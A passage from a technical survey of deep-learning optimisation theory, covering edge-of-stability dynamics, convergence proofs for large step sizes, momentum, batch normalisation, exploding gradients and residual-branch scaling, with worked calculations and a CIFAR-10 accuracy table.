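w₁ ← w₁ + ηe^(−w₁)w₂², w₂ ← (1 − 2ηe^(−w₁))w₂.

Let η = 1 and start at (−0.1, 0.1), where the curvature is 2.21, above the stability limit of 2. At first w₂ alternates in sign and grows in magnitude, and the loss more than triples in five steps, from 0.011 to 0.036. But as |w₂| grows, it pushes w₁ up faster. After the fifth step w₁ is positive, the curvature is below 2, and the oscillation starts to shrink. The loss then tends to zero, and the curvature ends at about 1.7.

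Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, show that the same correction operates in general. Let u be the displacement along the sharpest direction, and let s be the sharpness minus 2/η. To a good approximation,

u ← −(1 + ηs)u, s ← s + η(α − ½βu²).

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness's gradient. The β term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which are zero for a quadratic. At a displacement of u, they add ½u² times the gradient of the sharpness to the gradient of the loss, so a descent step also lowers the sharpness. While s is positive, u grows, and once u exceeds √(2α/β), the sharpness falls. When s becomes negative, u shrinks, and the sharpness eventually starts to rise again. In the valley example α is zero, so the sharpness falls and does not rise again.

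Damian and colleagues prove that gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping sharpness at or below 2/η. A version of the descent lemma holds on that path, which explains why the loss falls in the long run despite its spikes. The theorem covers on the order of 1/(η√α) steps and does not show that training reaches a minimum. It also assumes that α is positive and only one eigenvalue is at the limit. They checked their conditions numerically on small networks but did not prove that any network satisfies them. In practice, several eigenvalues reach the limit one after another, and the weights then move much more erratically.

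### Convergence theorems for large steps

Proofs of convergence at the edge of stability exist for much simpler models. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, studies losses of the form ℓ(w₁w₂), where ℓ is a function of one variable with a minimum at z⋆. Write ℓ₂, ℓ₃ and ℓ₄ for its second, third and fourth derivatives there. The minimum is product-stable if

3ℓ₃² − ℓ₂ℓ₄ > 0.

Gan proves that gradient descent with a small enough η converges if it starts close to a solution whose sharpness is slightly above 2/η. The product w₁w₂ first alternates between two values on either side of z⋆. Meanwhile, w₁² + w₂² slowly decreases, which lowers the sharpness to just below 2/η. The condition holds for binary cross-entropy. If both labels are equally common, then ℓ₂ = ¼, ℓ₃ = 0 and ℓ₄ = −⅛, so the left side of the condition is 1/32, and Gan's formula puts the final sharpness at about 2/η − 0.375η. For the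 squared loss, the left side is zero, so the two-weight example in the first section needs a separate proof.

*Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (MacDonald, Min and colleagues, 2025) covers models with any number of weights but only one equation to satisfy. It verifies its assumptions for the squared loss on a product of L weights. With target 1, the flattest solution has every weight equal to 1 and a sharpness of L, so the critical step size is 2/L, or ⅔ for three weights. With a step size slightly below 2/L, training is unstable for a while and then converges exponentially to a solution that is not quite the flattest. At exactly 2/L, it converges to the flattest solution, but only at a power-law rate. With a step size slightly above 2/L, the weights end up alternating between two points on either side of that solution, and the loss never reaches zero. These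 results also hold with certain activations between the layers, provided they equal the identity near the solution. A ReLU meets this condition when the target is positive, but the network is then linear wherever the theorem applies.

A third approach drops the restriction on the form of the model. Gan's *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) covers any loss with four continuous derivatives and a smooth surface of minima, which could include deep networks with smooth activations. The theorem applies near a minimum where the step size η is exactly 2/sharpness. It requires the Hessian to have a single largest eigenvalue and the loss to have positive curvature in every direction off the surface. If a certain combination of third and fourth derivatives is also positive at the minimum, and the sharpness is not constant to first order along the surface,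 then gradient descent from any nearby point converges to the surface. Experiments suggest that the derivative condition holds in practice, but no one has proved it for deep networks. The theorem also does not cover how training gets close to a minimum.

For classification there may be no minimum to approach, since the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Tarmoun and colleagues prove convergence rates for linear classifiers in this setting and verify their assumptions for symmetric, separable data. Emmanouilidis, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Large-Stepsize SGD for the Cross-Entropy Loss via Stochastic Lyapunov Stability*, cover SGD with any step size and any batch size b. For inputs of length at most 1, K classes and a margin γ, a linear classifier that starts at zero reaches an expected loss of at most

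(K − 1 + ln²(γ²ηt) + η²(1 + 1/b)²)/(γ²ηt)

at its best step among the first t. Take ten classes, γ = 0.1, batches of 128 and 100,000 steps. The bound is 0.058 for η = 1, 0.020 for η = 10 and 0.10 for η = 100, so a fairly large step size gives the best guarantee.

They also cover networks with one trainable hidden layer and fixed output weights, but only if the activation's slope is at most 1 and stays above a constant greater than 1/(1 + γ). For γ = 0.1, the slope must stay between about 0.91 and 1, so the activation is almost linear.

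None of these theorems shows that a deep nonlinear network reaches a low loss when trained from a random start with steps at the edge of stability. Many of the proofs in earlier sections rely on gradient flow, which has no step size and so cannot describe this regime. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) proposes replacing it with three coupled differential equations for the oscillation's centre, direction and size. These equations reproduced the loss spikes of a Vision Transformer on part of CIFAR-10. The derivation is heuristic, and Marion leaves open when it is valid.

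Momentum shifts the stability limit. On a quadratic with curvature a, the update is

w_{t+1} = w_t − ηaw_t + 0.9(w_t − w_{t−1}).

With momentum 0.9, a weight flips its sign at every step without growing or shrinking when ηa = 2 + 2×0.9, where η is the step size and a is the sharpness. At the recipe's step size of 0.1, this raises the limit on sharpness from 20 to 38. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises to this limit and stays there. Momentum also breaks the descent lemma, even at small step sizes, because each update follows a running sum of past gradients and can go uphill.

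### Batch normalisation couples the examples

Suppose one channel has the value 2 for an image. If the channel's values across the batch are 0, 1 and 2, normalisation turns the 2 into 1.22, and a ReLU passes it on. If the values are 2, 3 and 4, normalisation turns the same 2 into −1.22, and the ReLU outputs zero.

Most proofs treat a network's output on an example as a function of that example and the weights, but batch normalisation makes the output depend on the rest of the batch too. In very wide networks without normalisation, the similarity of two examples after a layer depends only on their lengths and similarity before it. With batch normalisation it depends on all B examples in the batch, so *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019) tracks a full B×B matrix through the layers. Proofs for SGD also can't assume that the average gradient over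 random batches equals the gradient of the full-batch loss, because normalising over 128 images defines a different function from normalising over 50,000.

Batch normalisation also makes F independent of the length of a filter. Multiplying the filter w by c > 0 multiplies the channel's mean and standard deviation by c, so F(cw) = F(w). The gradient at cw is then 1/c times the gradient at w, and the second derivatives are 1/c² times as large. Sharpness therefore has no upper bound near w = 0, and no single β satisfies the smoothness assumption of the descent lemma.

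The same invariance provides a remedy. Moving along w changes nothing, so the gradient is perpendicular to w, and by Pythagoras's theorem each step lengthens the filter:

‖w_{t+1}‖² = ‖w_t‖² + η²‖∇F(w_t)‖².

Only the direction of the filter w matters, and the effective step size for turning it is η/‖w‖². Suppose w and its gradient both have length 1 and η is 10, which is far too large. After one step, ‖w‖² is 101 and the effective step size has dropped from 10 to about 0.1.

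If the gradient at unit length keeps a constant size G, then ‖w‖² grows like ηG√(2t), and the effective step size approaches 1/(G√(2t)), which does not depend on η. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018) prove a theorem based on this idea in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*. With any constant step size for the normalised weights and a suitable one for the remaining parameters, the gradient shrinks as 1/√T over T steps of gradient descent. For SGD it shrinks as T^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Both rates match those for well-tuned step sizes. The theorem measures the gradient at filters of unit length, because increasing a filter's length would otherwise be enough to make its gradient small.

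This guarantees only a small gradient, not a low loss, so training may still end at a saddle. The activation must be smooth, which excludes the ReLU. The constants can be enormous, because the bound on the second derivatives may grow as the width to a power of order L. For width 64 and 110 layers, 64¹¹⁰ is about 10¹⁹⁹. Wang's theorem for normalised residual blocks, from the first section, likewise guarantees only a small gradient.

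Part of this argument fails under weight decay, because it relies on filters that never shrink. A decay of strength ω removes about 2ηω‖w‖² from the squared length at each step, and gradient steps add η²G²/‖w‖². The two balance when the effective step size is √(2ηω)/G. For η = 0.1 and ω = 0.0001, ignoring momentum, that is about 0.0045/G. Weight decay on a normalised filter therefore mainly controls the step size, and cutting η tenfold eventually reduces the effective step size only about threefold. Damian and colleagues cite a theorem by Lyu and colleagues showing that, on scale-invariant losses, gradient descent with weight decay and a small enough step size reduces the sharpness measured at unit length.

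### Exploding gradients in normalised networks without skips

Yang and colleagues prove that batch normalisation makes gradients explode in deep, fully connected networks without skip connections. Their result applies to infinitely wide networks at initialisation and holds for a broad range of activation functions. Changing the variance of the weights does not help, because normalisation cancels the change.

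A short calculation gives the rate for ReLU networks with large batches. If the normalised inputs to a layer are standard Gaussian, the ReLU outputs have a mean square of ½ and a mean of 1/√(2π). The next normalisation removes the part that all the examples share, which leaves a variance of

½ − 1/(2π) = (π − 1)/(2π),

and divides by its square root. On the way back, the ReLU halves the squared gradient on average, since half the units are off, and the division multiplies it by 2π/(π − 1). Each layer therefore multiplies the squared gradient by π/(π − 1), or about 1.47. Over 34 layers the gradient itself grows by a factor of almost 700, and over 110 layers by more than a billion.

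This seems to conflict with the normal-sized gradients that He and colleagues found in their plain networks, but the two findings may be compatible. Yang and colleagues observed that the gradients of different layers became much more similar in size after a single training step. Scale invariance may explain this, since a huge gradient makes a layer's weight vector much longer in one step, which shrinks the layer's later gradients.

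### Residual branches without a factor of 1/L

With batch normalisation, skip connections reduce this exponential growth to roughly linear growth in depth. In a residual network without normalisation, the standard random weights give each branch's output the same variance as its input, so the activation variance doubles at every block. After 54 blocks it is about 2×10¹⁶ times larger. De and Smith show that batch normalisation gives each branch an output variance of about 1 whatever its input. The activation variance then grows only to about ℓ after ℓ blocks, and the next branch supplies 1/(ℓ + 1) of the total. By the same estimate, the squared gradient grows by a factor of about 1 + 1/ℓ at block ℓ. Over L blocks these factors multiply to L + 1, which is 55 for the 110-layer network.

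De and Smith tested this explanation by removing batch normalisation and multiplying each branch by a single trainable number. They also tried dividing the output of every block by √2, which keeps the variance constant. The table gives test accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

| Network | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 93.5 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Multiplier starts at 1 | 93.0 | failed | failed |
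| Multiplier starts at 1/√(number of blocks) | 93.0 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Multiplier starts at 0 | 93.3 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Each block divided by √2 | 92.4 | 88.9 | failed |

Scaling down the residual branches gives nearly all the benefit of normalisation in very deep networks. Stable variance alone is not enough. Dividing the whole output of each block by √2 keeps the variance stable but also weakens the skip connection, so over 50 blocks the direct path would carry only 3×10⁻⁸ of the gradient.

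Scaling the residual branches by 1/√L is enough in practice but not for the proofs. If 1/√L replaced 1/L in Du and colleagues' proof for very wide residual networks, the growth bound would become (1 + c/√L)^L. For c = 2 and L = 54 blocks, the bound would be about 440,000 instead of 7, and the network would have to be wider to compensate. The smaller scale is also guaranteed only at initialisation, because training can enlarge the learned scales in the normalisation layers.

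Recent proofs still use the smaller scale. *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, from October 2026, includes a theorem for deep linear residual networks whose convergence rate does not worsen with depth. The theorem applies to gradient flow with each branch divided by the depth, and it requires the assumption that the products of the layers stay bounded throughout training.

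*Exploding and vanishing gradients in deep neural networks* (Borkar, 2026) analyses undivided branches using Lyapunov exponents, which are average growth rates per layer in the limit of infinite depth. If every layer stretches a vector by a factor of 1.1, the exponent is log 1.1, or about 0.095. Borkar assumes smooth blocks with independent, identically distributed weights and invertible Jacobians, and concludes that a skip connection brings the exponents closer to those of the identity, which are zero.

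The proof shows that (I + A)v points in a direction closer to v than Av does, but this does not imply, as the proof requires, that (I + A)v is on average shorter than Av. If A is the identity, the exponent is 0 without the skip connection and log 2 with it, so the skip connection causes the explosion. The assumption of identically distributed blocks also leaves out the effect that De and Smith found, where later branches contribute progressively less. With growth factors of 1 + 1/ℓ, the total growth over L blocks is only L + 1 and the exponent is zero.

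### Overlapping patches, downsampling and pooling

The single-filter proof needed separate patches so that their contents would be independent. To see what overlap does to it, take a 3×3 filter that moves one pixel at a time and has three equal rows, each with entries a, b and c. On independent Gaussian pixels, its outputs (before the ReLU) for two horizontally neighbouring patches have a correlation of

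(ab + bc)/(a² + b² + c²).

This correlation is ⅔ when all the filter's entries are 1 and −⅔ when its columns are filled with 1, −1 and 1 respectively. The correlation depends on the filter, so differentiating the loss adds shifted copies of w and w⋆ to the gradient. The gradient no longer lies in the plane of w and w⋆, and a step can increase the angle between them.

Overlap also interferes with the theorem of Ren and colleagues on random hierarchy models. In the input 1231 from the small example grammar, a network that reads every neighbouring pair also reads the middle pair, 23. This pair is one way of writing b, but here the 2 and the 3 come from different parents. Daniely's theorem allows overlap because every position has its own labels. The proof for very wide convolutional networks also allows it, because it only requires a limit on how much a layer can stretch a vector.

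Weight sharing removes another kind of independence. A layer with 16 filters on a 32×32 grid has 16,384 outputs, but only 16 independent sets of random weights. Proofs that average over many random units therefore have to average over channels, so a larger image does not make up for having few filters.

Downsampling interrupts the identity path. Where the 2015 networks go from a 32×32 grid to a 16×16 grid, the skip connection keeps every second row and column, which is 4,096 of the 16,384 values. The others reach the next stage only through the branch. The block's Jacobian therefore no longer has the form I + J, so the lower bound that limits how much the network can shrink a signal no longer holds. The differential-equation limit also fails to cover this step, because the number of entries in a vector cannot change continuously. One could analyse each stage as a separate flow, but the 110-layer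 network has only 18 blocks per stage, so an error of order 1/L would be three times as large as for a single flow through all 54 blocks.

Because the network averages over all positions at the end, shifting an image barely changes the output, apart from effects of the borders and the two-pixel strides. If the network ignored shifts completely, it could never fit different labels to an image and its shifted copy, and the tangent kernel would be singular on any dataset containing both. Ruling out parallel inputs, as the theorems for fitting arbitrary labels do, would then not be enough.

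Random shifts during training create many such near-copies, which push the kernel's smallest eigenvalue towards zero. In practice this does little harm, because the copies have the same label and the network doesn't need to tell them apart. But a proof based on the smallest eigenvalue must also cover near-copies with different labels.
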